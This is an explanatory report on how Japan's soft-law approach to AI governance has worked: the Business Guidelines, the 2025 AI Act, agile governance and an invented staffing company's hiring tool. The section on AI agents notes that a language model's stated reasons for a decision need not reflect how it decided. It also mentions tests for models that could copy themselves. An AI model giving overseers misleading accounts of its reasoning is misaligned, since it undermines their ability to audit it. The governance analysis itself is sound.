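# How Japan's soft-law approach to AI governance has performed in practice

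## What Japan's soft-law approach consists of

Japan governs artificial intelligence mainly through soft law, meaning rules or guidance that a government issues or endorses but cannot enforce with legal penalties. Hard law, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, imposes binding duties backed by orders, fines or other sanctions. Between 2023 and 2025 Japan put together guidelines for companies, an international code of conduct, a small safety institute and an AI law without penalties. In November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties for providers of advanced AI, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

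*Norms in New Technological Domains*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces the approach to January 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when Japan's economy ministry published voluntary guidelines for companies on putting AI principles into practice. The term "soft law" describes only the rules that apply to AI across all sectors. In fields where a malfunction can harm people, such as driving, medicine and finance, Japan has binding safety rules and adjusts them as the technology changes.

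### Why Japan chose guidelines

*中間とりまとめ* (2025), an interim report on whether Japan needed an AI law, gives the fullest official statement of the reasoning. Two advisory bodies under the Cabinet Office, the AI Strategy Council and the AI study group (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会), issued it in February 2025. The study group's members came from universities, law firms, industry and a consumer association, and they took evidence from Google, Microsoft and Meta, among others.

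The starting point was that few people in Japan used AI. A 2024 government white paper put the share of individuals using generative AI at 9.1% in Japan, against 56.3% in China, 46.3% in the United States and 34.6% in Germany. Among companies, the share was 46.8% in Japan and roughly 85% in both the United States and China. A government that wants more AI has reason to avoid rules that might deter developers. In the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), however, the government acknowledged in July 2026 that Japan had fallen further behind growing countries in AI use and private investment by 2025. This does not prove that the guidelines failed, since low use has many possible causes, but light rules alone were not enough to produce rapid uptake.

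The advisory bodies' second worry was that a new regulation might make Japanese companies, which have a reputation for taking compliance seriously, hold back research and services further than the regulation required. They offered no measurement of this. CSIS cites much the same trait as a reason soft law may work in Japan, since most businesses there accept and follow non-binding norms. The two arguments are in tension, because if companies treat guidance almost as they treat law, guidance should make them hesitate too, and its advantage over statutes shrinks.

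The remaining argument was that existing law already covered most risks from AI. The advisory bodies drew up a table that listed risks from AI alongside the statutes that already covered them: privacy law for personal data used in training, copyright law for imitated characters, and vehicle and product-liability law for a self-driving car that injures someone. They also listed past criminal cases, including one in which generative AI helped to write a computer virus and another in which a fraudster used it to invent a woman and extract money from victims. The only risk without a statute was that humans lose control of an artificial general intelligence. Some of the matches are weak, however. For the risk that a person becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI, despairs and takes their own life, the table lists only the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention.

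The advisory bodies therefore concluded that, as a rule of thumb, the state should keep legal regulation for problems that companies' voluntary efforts cannot be expected to solve. They reasoned that penalties give the authorities real force, but lawmakers need time to define exactly what is forbidden, and the resulting rules are rigid. Guidelines can change as fast as the technology, but they rely on companies' goodwill.

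It is not clear that public opinion favored soft law. The advisory bodies cited a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in 17 countries, in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share in any country surveyed, and 77% wanted regulation. CSIS gives as the main reason for soft law that the Japanese public is less anxious than Western publics about a future AI that threatens humanity. Both can be true, because a person may not worry about that threat and still want rules against fraud. But the survey makes it hard to explain the choice of soft law simply by a lack of public concern.

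According to CSIS, guidelines also have limits: they reduce unintended risks, mainly in large companies, but often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms, and malicious actors ignore them.

### The instruments

Japan's internal affairs and economy ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, merging three earlier sets of guidance (総務省・経済産業省, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要*, 2024). The guidelines address everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in the course of business, including public bodies. In the current version, 1.2 of March 2026, the ministries describe the guidelines as non-binding soft law and add that existing statutes continue to apply (総務省・経済産業省, *AI事業者ガイドライン*, 2026).

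The international part of Japan's approach is the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Japan chaired the G7 group of large democracies in 2023, started talks on generative AI after that year's summit in Hiroshima, and secured agreement on the code in October. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has run a questionnaire called the reporting framework, in which AI developers publish how they follow the code.

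The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. Its staff study how to test AI systems for safety, write guidance on the subject and work with their counterparts abroad. The two ministries do not list licensing or punishing anyone among its tasks.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Act in 2025 to promote the research, development and use of AI. The Act gave guidelines and government inquiries a statutory basis and created a headquarters in the cabinet to run AI policy.

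The Act requires the cabinet to adopt an AI strategy, called the AI Basic Plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025 and a second in July 2026, with the declared aim of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. In the draft budget for fiscal 2026, the government prioritized development over governance, setting aside 455.9 billion of 502.7 billion yen for developing AI and 1.1 billion for governing it, according to the law firm White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*.

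In December 2025 the new headquarters issued the Appropriateness Guidelines, a separate document that is easy to confuse with the Business Guidelines. Article 13 of the AI Act calls for the Appropriateness Guidelines, which cover everyone who develops or uses AI, including ordinary citizens. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on the Japanese rules, orders the texts by abstraction: the Act sets principles, the Appropriateness Guidelines turn them into general expectations, and the Business Guidelines are the working manual. Statutes on privacy, copyright and individual industries apply alongside all of them.

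The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | G7 summit in Hiroshima; the Cabinet Office sets up the AI Strategy Council | CSIS |
| October 2023 | G7 leaders issue their statement on the Hiroshima process and agree the code | Ministries' overview |
| 14 February 2024 | J-AISI opens | The two ministries |
| 19 April 2024 | The ministries publish the Business Guidelines | Ministries' overview |
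| 4 February 2025 | The advisory bodies recommend a law to support guidelines and inquiries | The advisory bodies |
| 28 May 2025 | The Diet passes the AI Act | One Asia Lawyers |
| 1 September 2025 | The Act takes full effect | One Asia Lawyers |
| 19 and 23 December 2025 | The headquarters issues the Appropriateness Guidelines; the cabinet adopts the first AI Basic Plan | White & Case |
| 31 March 2026 | The ministries publish version 1.2 of the Business Guidelines | One Asia Lawyers |
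| 14 July 2026 | The cabinet adopts the second AI Basic Plan | One Asia Lawyers |
| 27 November 2026 | A government panel outlines a bill with penalties | Jiji Press |

### Inside the AI Act

In February 2024, a team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a stricter bill that would have required companies with advanced AI systems to notify the government and report to it. CSIS interprets the motive as partly diplomatic, because the party did not want other countries to criticise Japan for inadequate legislation if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere. The cabinet followed the advisory bodies instead, and the bill it sent to the Diet on 28 February 2025 left out those duties.

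The Diet passed a "basic law", a Japanese type of statute that sets principles and instructs the state to make policy. Most of its 28 articles address the government. It defines AI by its function of replacing human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, rather than by a technique such as deep learning, so the law need not change with each new method.

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters is at the centre of Japan's approach. Articles 19 to 25 of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025, official English text) make the Prime Minister its chair, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy its deputies, and all other ministers its members. The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan and coordinates the ministries, and the Cabinet Office does its administrative work. It may request documents and explanations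 from public bodies and, where it finds this particularly necessary, ask anyone else for cooperation. It first met on 12 September 2025. White & Case report that a council of around forty officials and a team of outside AI experts sit below it.

Putting the whole cabinet in one body settles who coordinates but does not supply people who understand the technology. CSIS points out that the Cabinet Office relies on staff posted briefly from other ministries, and that AI expertise is scarce outside the internal affairs and economy ministries. It adds that a new headquarters could divide authority further.

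Article 7 is the most important article for companies. It covers any business that develops AI products, provides them or uses AI in its work. It encourages these businesses to "endeavour" to make active use of AI, but requires that they "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. The Act doesn't list what businesses must do to cooperate, so the scope of the duty depends on what governments later ask for. The text also doesn't specify whether the duty applies to companies abroad, which matters because foreign firms supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. One Asia Lawyers note that the responsible minister told the Diet in April 2025 that the Act covers foreign businesses serving people or companies in Japan.

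A company that breaches its duty to cooperate under the AI Act faces no fine. Under Article 16, the state can gather information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice, but no article lets it order a company to do anything. Although the AI Act is a statute, its demands on companies are soft law in the sense used here, because they carry no sanctions.

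The advisory bodies expected a statute to exert some discipline by stating what businesses must do, even without penalties. The law firm One Asia Lawyers warns clients that the lack of penalties does not remove legal risk, partly because official guidance can damage a company's reputation and partly because the law may get stricter. When the lower house committee approved the bill, it attached a resolution asking the government to consider risk-based regulation if new dangers appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. Such resolutions show what legislators expect, but neither they nor a law firm's warning can settle whether a duty without penalties changes how companies behave.

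The Act also has a review clause, which requires the government to examine how the law is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures it then finds necessary. The clause sets no deadline. In the second AI Basic Plan, the cabinet promised to review its AI rules, including the Act, "proactively and continuously". The outline of the bill with penalties followed, less than fifteen months after the Act took full effect.

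### Four levels of evidence

These instruments are harder to evaluate than to describe, because very different facts can all be counted as success. Four levels of evidence help to distinguish these facts. Awareness means people in a company know a rule exists. Adoption means the company has formally accepted it, for instance in a board decision, a published policy or a signed pledge. Practice means staff work differently as a result. Outcome means a change in the world, such as fewer leaks of personal data or fewer people wrongly refused a job.

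Hoshikawa Staffing is an invented company that places temporary workers and employs 300 people. Its legal manager reads the Business Guidelines and ticks "familiar with the contents" in a survey. The board then approves an AI policy based on the guidelines and publishes it on the company's website. The policy includes a paragraph on fairness and a promise that a person will check every important decision. Hoshikawa now meets the tests for awareness and adoption.

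Recruiters at Hoshikawa rank applications with a tool that the company bought two years earlier. They have forty vacancies to fill by Friday, so they call the top ten applicants on each list without opening the other files. Nobody has tested whether the tool marks down older applicants, and nobody records when a recruiter overrules it. The recruiters work exactly as they did before the board met. Hoshikawa fails on practice, and because it keeps no records, neither its managers nor anyone outside can tell whether applicants fare better or worse. A survey that covered only whether companies have an AI policy would still count Hoshikawa as a success.

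If the recruiters did begin testing the tool a year later, that alone would not show that the guidelines caused the change. A large client might have demanded the tests in a contract, a rejected applicant might have complained, or the vendor might have built the tests into an update. The usual way to separate these causes is to compare companies that a rule covers with similar companies that it does not. The Business Guidelines make that comparison difficult because they began to apply to every business in Japan on the same day in April 2024.

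## Agile governance and whether its review cycle has worked

Agile governance is the policy model behind Japan's guidelines. Under it, government, companies and other parties agree on goals, then repeatedly test and revise the rules for reaching them. A study group that the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set up in 2019 worked out the model in three reports, released in July 2020, July 2021 and August 2022, according to METI's *Report "Agile Governance Update" Compiled* (2022). The economist Noriyuki Yanagawa chaired the group, which included law professors, engineers and company executives. The reports cover digital technology in general, with AI as the main example of a system whose behaviour is hard to predict.

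In the first report, *Governance Innovation*, METI (2020) argued that conventional regulation suits a society that changes slowly. Lawmakers write detailed rules, inspectors check on companies periodically, and courts punish whoever broke a rule. With AI, the rules go out of date quickly, it is hard to hold one person liable for a machine's decision, and companies know far more about their systems than officials do. METI therefore wanted laws to state the goal and leave the method to companies, supported by non-binding guidelines. Under this model, a law might forbid age discrimination in hiring, and guidelines would suggest how to test hiring software for it.

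### The cycle, step by step

METI (2021), in *Governance Innovation Ver. 2*, gave the model its name and its cycle. Hoshikawa, the invented staffing company whose recruiters rank applicants with a bought-in tool, would go through it like this:

1. **Analyse conditions and risks.** Managers find out how far recruiters rely on the tool, which laws apply and which applicants a bad ranking could hurt.
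2. **Set goals.** They decide to fill vacancies quickly without rejecting people for their age, and settle how much speed they will give up for fairness.
3. **Design the system.** This covers technology, rules and organisation. Hoshikawa plans a quarterly test of the rankings by age group, tells recruiters to record each time they overrule the tool, and names a manager who can switch it off.
4. **Operate it.** Recruiters follow the design while managers monitor the data. The company tells applicants how it uses the tool and where they can complain.
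5. **Evaluate.** After three months, managers compare the test results with the goal.
6. **Revise.** If the tool still marks down older applicants, managers change the design. If circumstances have changed, they go back to the first step.

The cycle has two loops. In the inner loop, the company keeps its goal and redesigns the system until the system meets it. METI's *Agile Governance Update* (2022) equated this with "plan, do, check, act", a standard management routine. In the outer loop, the company reconsiders the conditions and the goals. Suppose Hoshikawa's vendor replaces the ranking tool with an AI agent that writes to applicants and books interviews on its own. The quarterly test could show perfect results and still miss the new risks, so Hoshikawa would have to reconsider what it is trying to prevent.

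Governments apply the same two loops to their rules. For the Business Guidelines, the government uses the inner loop to check whether companies that have the guidelines treat people better or cause fewer accidents. It uses the outer loop to check whether technology or society has changed so much that the guidelines need different content. METI's study group wanted both checks done, using data, for every law, standard and guideline. In 2020 it had already called for frequent reviews with "evidence-based impact assessment", using data from monitoring.

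### What the model needs besides revision

Agile governance can include binding rules, so it is not the same as soft law. METI's 2022 report gives an example in which regulation sets the required level of safety and companies choose how to reach it. The report also allows for detailed binding rules for very dangerous technology, such as nuclear power plants.

The group also proposed heavy sanctions. After an accident that a company could not have foreseen, prosecutors would hold off on prosecuting if the company shared what it knew, helped investigators and promised improvements. A company that refused would face large fines and could lose its product's certification. The sanctions were meant partly to make companies share information, which evaluation depends on. For the same reason, the group wanted a central hub to collect reports of accidents and near-misses. One way to supply it would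 be to require companies to buy insurance and have the insurers pool their accident data.

METI had evidence that companies can follow soft rules in name only. Japan's code for listed companies uses "comply or explain", which asks a company either to follow a principle or to state publicly why it does not. In survey results METI presented in 2018, 50% of responding companies said they tended to comply as much as possible rather than explain. Another 28% said they complied only formally and had yet to carry out some of the measures in substance. The study group concluded that companies should both commit to goals and explain how they pursue them.

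Japan already has a law that works roughly this way. Under an act on digital platforms in force since 2021, designated platform companies submit a self-assessment, the economy minister reviews it with input from business partners, consumers and academics, and the ministry publishes the result. The Business Guidelines require no such report, and the AI Act has no fines to compel one. Japan's AI policy therefore adopted the revision cycle but left out much of the information-gathering meant to inform it. The closest equivalent to the hub came in July 2026, almost four years after the last METI report. In the second AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office promised to collect information on risk incidents at the AI headquarters and use it to prompt ministries to review their guidelines.

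The Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby, also raised the lack of incentives when it commented on the draft of that plan in June 2026. It asked that companies following the guidelines face less liability when something goes wrong, arguing that they otherwise have no incentive to follow soft law. The association has an interest in lower liability, but the METI group had also thought companies would need incentives.

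### The revisions and their causes

In July 2025 Shiho Nagano, a METI official, described the Business Guidelines as a "living document" that the ministries update about once or twice a year, with no fixed schedule. The ministries have kept roughly to that pace, judging by the dates two law firms give for the first four versions (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2025, for the first three; Kitahama Partners, *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)*, 2026, for the fourth).

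| Date | Document | Main cause | Input | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2024 | Business Guidelines 1.0 | Issues paper by the AI Strategy Council; three older sets of guidance to merge | Expert panels; a month of public comment | The two ministries |
| 22 November 2024 | Version 1.01 | Routine update | Not specified | The two ministries |
| 28 March 2025 | Version 1.1 | Spread of generative AI; first AI agents | Panel members' opinions, company questionnaire and interviews, research on trends | The two ministries |
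| 23 December 2025 | First AI Basic Plan | The AI Act requires a plan | Not specified | Cabinet Office |
| 31 March 2026 | Version 1.2 | AI agents; AI that controls machines | Panel members' opinions, company questionnaire, research on trends | The two ministries |
| 14 July 2026 | Second AI Basic Plan | AI agents; cyberattacks; Japan's lag in AI use and investment | Figures on use and investment; less than a week of public comment | Cabinet Office; the association |

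Four versions in under two years is fast for official guidance. Two of the three documents that version 1.0 replaced dated from 2017 and 2019, before the current generation of AI existed. Version 1.1 added retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, while companies were just starting to use it.

For version 1.2, the secretariat collected opinions from 15 to 31 October 2025 and had sorted them into a list of issues by 2 December. Most concerned new technology, the description of risks and further case studies, but one heading was how to get businesses to use the guidelines. Two panels, one under each ministry, discussed drafts in March, and the ministries published the new version at the end of that month. The internal affairs ministry's chart of roles also includes J-AISI and the consulting firm PwC, a contractor for both ministries, but no separate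 body responsible for checking whether the previous version had worked.

In their March 2025 paper on version 1.1, the ministries argued for an update because generative AI was advancing and spreading, more AI risks were turning into actual incidents, and new risks such as changes to society were appearing. A year later, they used almost the same sentence in the paper on version 1.2, replacing "generative AI" with "AI agents and physical AI". Physical AI means AI that acts through robots and other machines. The ministries thus cited incidents as a reason to add new warnings, but neither argument depended on what companies had done with the earlier warnings.

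The panels' minutes give the same impression. According to METI's minutes, *第 6回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2025), its guideline panel met online for ninety minutes on 17 March 2025, eleven days before version 1.1 was published. Members praised the draft as comprehensive, practical and flexible. One welcomed the examples from companies but cautioned that inclusion did not amount to government approval. Members were more demanding at the panel's meeting of 5 March 2026. One pointed out that the passage on security called only for measures that were "reasonable" by the technical standards of the day, and wanted it to name specific ones, such as running an AI system in an isolated environment. Others asked for fail-safe design in physical AI and for a basic account of how responsibility is divided between AI agents and humans. These comments are useful for improving the text, but experts cannot tell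 from a draft whether the guidelines have changed how people work.

In the questionnaire for version 1.2, the ministries asked companies about their use of the guidelines. Their answers give the ministries some evidence on awareness and adoption, but not on outcomes.

The AI Basic Plan is a partial exception. When the cabinet replaced the first plan after less than seven months, it gave the rise of AI agents as the main reason, but it also cited a measured result, the widening gap in AI use and investment. This is an example of the inner loop, in which a disappointing result against a goal leads to a new plan. However, that result measures the promotion of AI. On harm, the cabinet referred to recent cases involving people's likenesses, recordings of their voices and copyright that had "drawn public attention", but did not count them.

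The outer loop in METI's model exists to revise rules when technology changes, and in Japan it has worked well. The inner loop has barely started on safety, because the ministries have revised the Business Guidelines three times without establishing what the first version achieved.

### Less than a week for comments

Officials who lack measurements depend more on what outsiders tell them. The ministries took public comments on version 1.0 of the Business Guidelines from 20 January to 19 February 2024. For the second AI Basic Plan, which has much wider reach, the Cabinet Office allowed less than a week, according to the Japan Association of New Economy. The association acknowledged that the law did not require a consultation, but argued that this was too little time to take in industry's views and asked for about a month. It said it had also complained in 2025, when the government handled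 the Appropriateness Guidelines in a similar way.

The association wants light regulation, which may have influenced its complaint about the short comment period. But the length of the period is a fact, and a short one probably hurts other groups more. The association has a policy department and managed to submit 25 numbered comments in time, which a patients' group or a small-town employer would have found harder.

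The cabinet adopted the plan three weeks after the association's letter. Some of the association's requests were minor and easy to check. It asked the government to move a list of five types of AI worker from a footnote into the main text or drop the details, and to add sources to two other footnotes, on human responsibility and human agency. In the adopted plan, the list is still in a footnote and the other two footnotes still have no sources. One organisation's editorial suggestions are a small sample, and officials may have had good reasons to reject them, but they give no sign that the consultation changed much.

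Short consultations also undermine the model. METI's study group started from the premise that companies hold most of the information about AI and that the state must get it from them, and a week of consultation in June is a poor way to do that. The expert panels partly make up for this, but outsiders cannot always follow their discussions promptly. When the government's expert panel on AI strategy met on 26 October 2026, the Cabinet Office published the papers, but two weeks later it had still not posted a summary of what members said.

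### The search for indicators

In the second plan, the cabinet promised to "set appropriate benchmarks", monitor them, and revise the plan once a year as a rule. Work on the benchmarks began that autumn. According to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026), a news report on the October meeting, a working group of six would examine whether the plan's existing indicators were suitable. The group was due to hold its first meeting in November and settle the indicators and monitoring method by the end of the fiscal year in March 2027. One of its members, the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, had also sat on METI's agile governance study group.

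The group's members were to consider the sensible questions of how to measure whether AI changes the way organisations work, which adoption rates don't show, and whether to track public and private investment. The Cabinet Office already had detailed figures on adoption. In a July 2025 web survey of 96,156 workers, 46.8% of those in information and communications said their workplace had introduced generative AI or was at least trying it out, compared with 8.9% in health and social care.

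The indicators that 日本時事新聞 describes measure how much AI Japan uses and what it gains from it, not whether the Business Guidelines reduce harm. To assess that, the ministries would need figures such as the share of staffing companies that test their software for age bias, or the number of justified complaints about AI decisions. The working group could still add safety indicators before March.

It can make sense to revise guidelines before measuring their effects. A good evaluation of the 2024 guidelines might have taken two years, and by then it would have described how companies used chatbots when their staff were already handing work to agents. Guidance that is roughly right and available may help more than guidance tested on an obsolete product. But rapid revision also has drawbacks. The ministries recorded the concern that the guidelines were growing longer just as local governments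 and small businesses were starting to need them. The business association worried about the expense of adapting to changing rules and about companies having to reconcile guidance from several ministries. Frequent changes also make evaluation harder, since a company that adopted version 1.1 in the summer of 2025 had used it for less than a year when version 1.2 appeared.

The ministries could have revised the guidelines quickly and still measured whether companies' practices changed. They could have picked a few practices that matter under any version of the guidelines, such as testing a system before use and recording its failures, and asked the same companies about them every year from 2024. By the end of 2026 they would have had three rounds of answers. Those answers would have shown whether practices had changed, though they would not have proved that the guidelines were the cause.

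The government is due to produce a third AI Basic Plan around June 2027, the first that could draw on the new indicators. Work on the AI Act went ahead without them. A separate working group on the legal framework was due to start in late October 2026, with George Shishido, vice-chair of METI's old study group, among its seven members, and a government panel outlined the bill with penalties a month later. The working group was concerned that highly capable AI could endanger lives if people misused it or it behaved unexpectedly. It would be a mistake to wait until that kind of harm has been measured before acting. But this doesn't excuse the lack of figures on hiring software and customer-service chatbots, which are already in everyday use and whose failures the ministries could count.

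## What the AI Guidelines for Business ask of a company

The Business Guidelines are a voluntary manual for managing the risks of AI at work. The official English text, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) by the internal affairs ministry (MIC) and METI, covers what companies should do and why in 41 pages. An appendix of more than 180 pages covers how to do it. According to MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026), the appendix describes how the city of Kobe and ten companies, including NEC, SoftBank and IBM, manage their AI.

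The AI Guidelines for Business ask each company to match its effort to the severity and likelihood of harm, within the limits of its resources. They warn that a company may lose business if society finds its efforts insufficient.

### Three roles

A company first identifies its role, which determines the chapters that apply to it. An AI developer builds and trains models and adjusts them afterwards. An AI provider builds a model into a product or service and supplies it to others. An AI business user uses such a system in its work. The guidelines do not cover people who use AI privately or those who only supply data. A company that develops, provides or uses the AI is responsible for the data it holds.

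One company can have several roles at once. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further for its own purpose) and then supplies the resulting system, which makes it both a developer and a provider. A company that uses a code-generating tool to write an AI system and then sells that system is both a business user and a provider. A retailer or a staffing agency could easily become a developer by fine-tuning a model without thinking of itself as one, and so overlook a chapter that applies to it.

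### Ten principles

The AI Guidelines for Business center on ten principles for all three roles. Companies should carry out the first seven themselves and work with the rest of society on the other three: education, fair competition and innovation. For most of the seven, the guidelines add items for particular roles.

| Principle | Asked of every company | Example of an added item |
|---|---|---|
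| Human-centric | Respect human rights; do not use AI to manipulate people's decisions | None |
| Safety | Analyse risks, keep AI under human control as necessary, plan for failures | Provider: examine how customers' conditions differ from those the developer expected |
| Fairness | Try to remove harmful bias; decide whether the remaining bias is acceptable | Developer: train on representative data |
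| Privacy | Obey privacy law and publish a privacy policy | Business user: do not enter personal data improperly |
| Security | Take measures that are reasonable for the technology of the day | Provider: follow new kinds of attack and deal with vulnerabilities |
| Transparency | Keep logs; tell people that AI is in use and what its limits are | Developer: keep work records for later checks |
| Accountability | Name a responsible person, keep documents, report on how the company follows the principles | Business user: explain AI-assisted evaluations to the people evaluated, if they ask |

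The principles can conflict. The ministries acknowledge that a developer who concentrates on accuracy may weaken privacy or fairness, and that strong privacy protection may reduce transparency. They leave the choice to the developer, who should weigh business risks against effects on society.

### What management should do

The guidelines tell managers to run the agile governance cycle. The main text also asks companies to decide, after the risk analysis, whether to use the AI at all, a step that is easy to skip after a good vendor demonstration. Executives are asked to lead the work themselves and to treat it as an investment rather than a cost.

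The appendix divides the cycle into fourteen "behavioral goals". Before setting a policy, managers should understand the risks of the system, how society is likely to receive it and how much their own staff know about AI. When they design the management system, they should require checks for gaps between the policy and what the AI does. They should also train staff, prepare for incidents and later verify that the management system works. The goal on disclosure is weaker, since companies need only "consider" disclosing how they govern AI.

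### Extra items for advanced AI

Every company that works with AI should also follow twelve principles from the Hiroshima process, "when and as relevant and appropriate". For developers of advanced AI systems, the ministries reprint the Hiroshima code, which is much more specific than the ten principles. Developers should use both internal and independent external tests to find out, for instance, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could copy itself. They should publish a report on each significant new release and protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run the model.

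In the provisional English translation, all companies "should act in accordance with" the twelve general principles, but developers of the most powerful systems are only "encouraged to refer to" the code. The ministries also expect developers who follow the code to take part in the OECD's reporting framework.

The definition of an advanced AI system is also loose. It covers the most advanced systems, "including the cutting-edge foundation models and generative AI systems", but sets no threshold for computing power or ability. A Japanese company that trains a medium-sized language model therefore has to decide for itself whether the code applies.

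### AI agents and physical AI

Version 1.2 defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously, even if only to a limited degree, to achieve a specific goal. Physical AI, under its definition, also works out what to do and acts without human intervention once people have given it an objective.

Most of the practical advice on both is in the appendix. According to the ministries' summary of the changes, providers should build in points where a person decides, give an agent only the permissions it needs, and restrict which tools it can use. If Hoshikawa, the invented staffing company, used an agent to book interviews, the agent might be allowed to read recruiters' calendars but not delete applications. With physical AI, providers should also erase personal data left in the hardware. Business users should regularly check the record of what the system did and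 have a person decide when its output could cause serious harm.

The AI Guidelines for Business warn developers that when a large language model gives reasons for a decision, the reasons are plausible but don't describe how it reached the decision internally. A company therefore hasn't audited its agent if it only asks the agent why it did something and files the answer.

The guidelines mention "agentic AI", in which several agents work together, in a footnote. The ministries planned to add a fuller definition and cover its risks in later years.

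### A hiring tool, step by step

Suppose Hoshikawa replaces its old ranking tool with a service that uses a language model to read and rank job applications. It buys the service ready-made, so it is a business user.

Hoshikawa first has to judge how risky the tool is. The guidelines contain no official list of high-risk uses, but the appendix refers companies to the list in the EU AI Act, which includes software that filters job applications. Hoshikawa rates the tool as high-risk and could then proceed as follows.

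| Task | What the guidelines ask | What Hoshikawa does | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Stay within the uses the provider intended; confirm that the tool works as specified | Reads the vendor's instructions and runs the tool on 200 old applications | Only someone with access to its files |
| Assess | Look for unfair bias, including bias by age | Compares the shortlists by age group | Only someone with access to its files |
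| Record | Log inputs, outputs and reasons as far as possible | Saves every ranking and every case in which a recruiter overrules it | Only someone with access to its files |
| Record | Name a person responsible for accountability | Appoints the legal manager | Anyone, if Hoshikawa publishes the name |
| Disclose | Tell people that AI will help to evaluate them | Puts a notice on the application form | Any applicant |
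| Disclose | Explain the evaluation on request; run a help desk at a reasonable level | Gives an email address and answers questions | Any applicant who asks |
| Monitor | Have a person make a reasonable judgement | Tells recruiters to open each file before rejecting anyone | Only someone with access to its files |
| Monitor | Check the output periodically and objectively, as necessary | Repeats the age comparison every quarter | Anyone, if Hoshikawa publishes the results |

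Suppose the tool ranks a 58-year-old applicant 212th out of 230. The form carries a notice that Hoshikawa uses AI. She writes to ask why she was rejected, and the legal manager replies that the company considered her experience and its clients' needs. As far as she can see, Hoshikawa has followed the guidelines.

The AI Guidelines for Business ask companies for human judgement that allows for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They suggest that anyone who approves an AI system's judgement should first think through the reasons independently. In hiring, whether a company does this depends on the recruiter. If the recruiter calls the ten applicants the system ranked highest and never opens another applicant's file, nobody has made a judgement about her, and she has no way of finding this out.

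Outsiders can mostly check only the items that take little effort, such as a notice, a policy and an email address. They can't see the bias test or the human review, which have more effect on whether older applicants get a fair chance. An outsider could send in many pairs of invented applications that differ only in age and compare the replies. This would reveal a difference in treatment, but not whether the tool or the recruiters caused it.

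Hoshikawa's duties would grow if it did more with the tool. If it fine-tuned the model on ten years of its own hiring decisions, it would become a developer and should check that the data are representative, because a model trained on the choices of recruiters who preferred younger people is likely to learn the same preference. If it also sold rankings to client companies, it would become a provider. It should then regularly examine the output for bias and, as necessary, press the underlying model's developer to re-examine it.

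The guidelines give the applicant no right to compensation. In an April 2026 guide, METI treated harm that AI causes to third parties as a matter for existing negligence and product liability law.

### Checklists, a chatbot and a user guide

Few small companies will read more than 200 pages of guidelines before buying a chatbot. The ministries have produced several aids, partly in response to concern about the length.

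The shortest of these documents is the ministries' checklist, which reduces the principles to nine yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the company has drawn up policies on matters such as AI governance and privacy, which a manager can check in company records. Another asks whether the company ensures safety so that AI harms nobody's life, body, property or mind, or the environment. Few managers would answer "no" to that question, though an honest one could not be sure that "yes" was true. The last question asks only whether the company is considering specific measures. A second checklist covers the Hiroshima principles.

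The worksheet that comes with the checklist is more useful because it makes a company write down its measures and a date for reviewing them. The company should also decide beforehand who will be responsible for carrying them out. MIC and METI encourage companies to adapt both documents and drop unneeded worksheet items. This makes sense for a small business, but it also lets a company delete items it finds awkward.

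The ministries' draft user guide of March 2026 is for companies that are just starting. It recommends four preparations:

- Keep an inventory of which departments use which AI, for what purpose and with what data.
- Set up a desk where staff can get advice on risks, and define which cases must go there.
- Set up a channel for reporting incidents, and rehearse the response.
- Write internal rules and teach them to staff.

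A company can use its existing structures for advice and incident reports. In the guide's example of the second preparation, high-risk uses need approval from a risk-assessment body, while the department checks everything else itself. This would help Hoshikawa, because its recruiters would no longer be the only people judging their own tool. But the guide also says that companies face the problem of having no standard for telling large risks from small ones, and responds that each company should define its own risk levels.

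Some companies that already use the guidelines told the ministries that the guidelines had helped them notice gaps in their own governance, or had given them a common vocabulary across departments and with other companies. Others valued being able to tell outsiders that they consulted the guidelines, a benefit that requires adopting them but not changing how anyone works.

The chatbot is a rule-based program, much simpler than the systems the guidelines are mostly about. A user picks a role and a topic, or types a question, and gets information from the guidelines. Oh-Ebashi report that the chatbot works in several languages, including English, but that its user guide had no English version by the summer of 2026. The checklist and worksheet are also available only in Japanese, which makes them less useful to the foreign companies that supply much of Japan's AI.

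### How the Appropriateness Guidelines fit in

MIC and METI say in a footnote to the Business Guidelines that the Appropriateness Guidelines, issued separately under the AI Act, are meant to encourage voluntary and proactive efforts by everyone involved with AI. One Asia Lawyers sees the two sets of guidelines as together covering what the Act leaves open.

If the 58-year-old applicant uses a chatbot at home to write her application, the Appropriateness Guidelines apply to her, but the Business Guidelines do not. Both apply to Hoshikawa, whose staff would find the Business Guidelines more practical because these divide the work by role and include examples and a worksheet.

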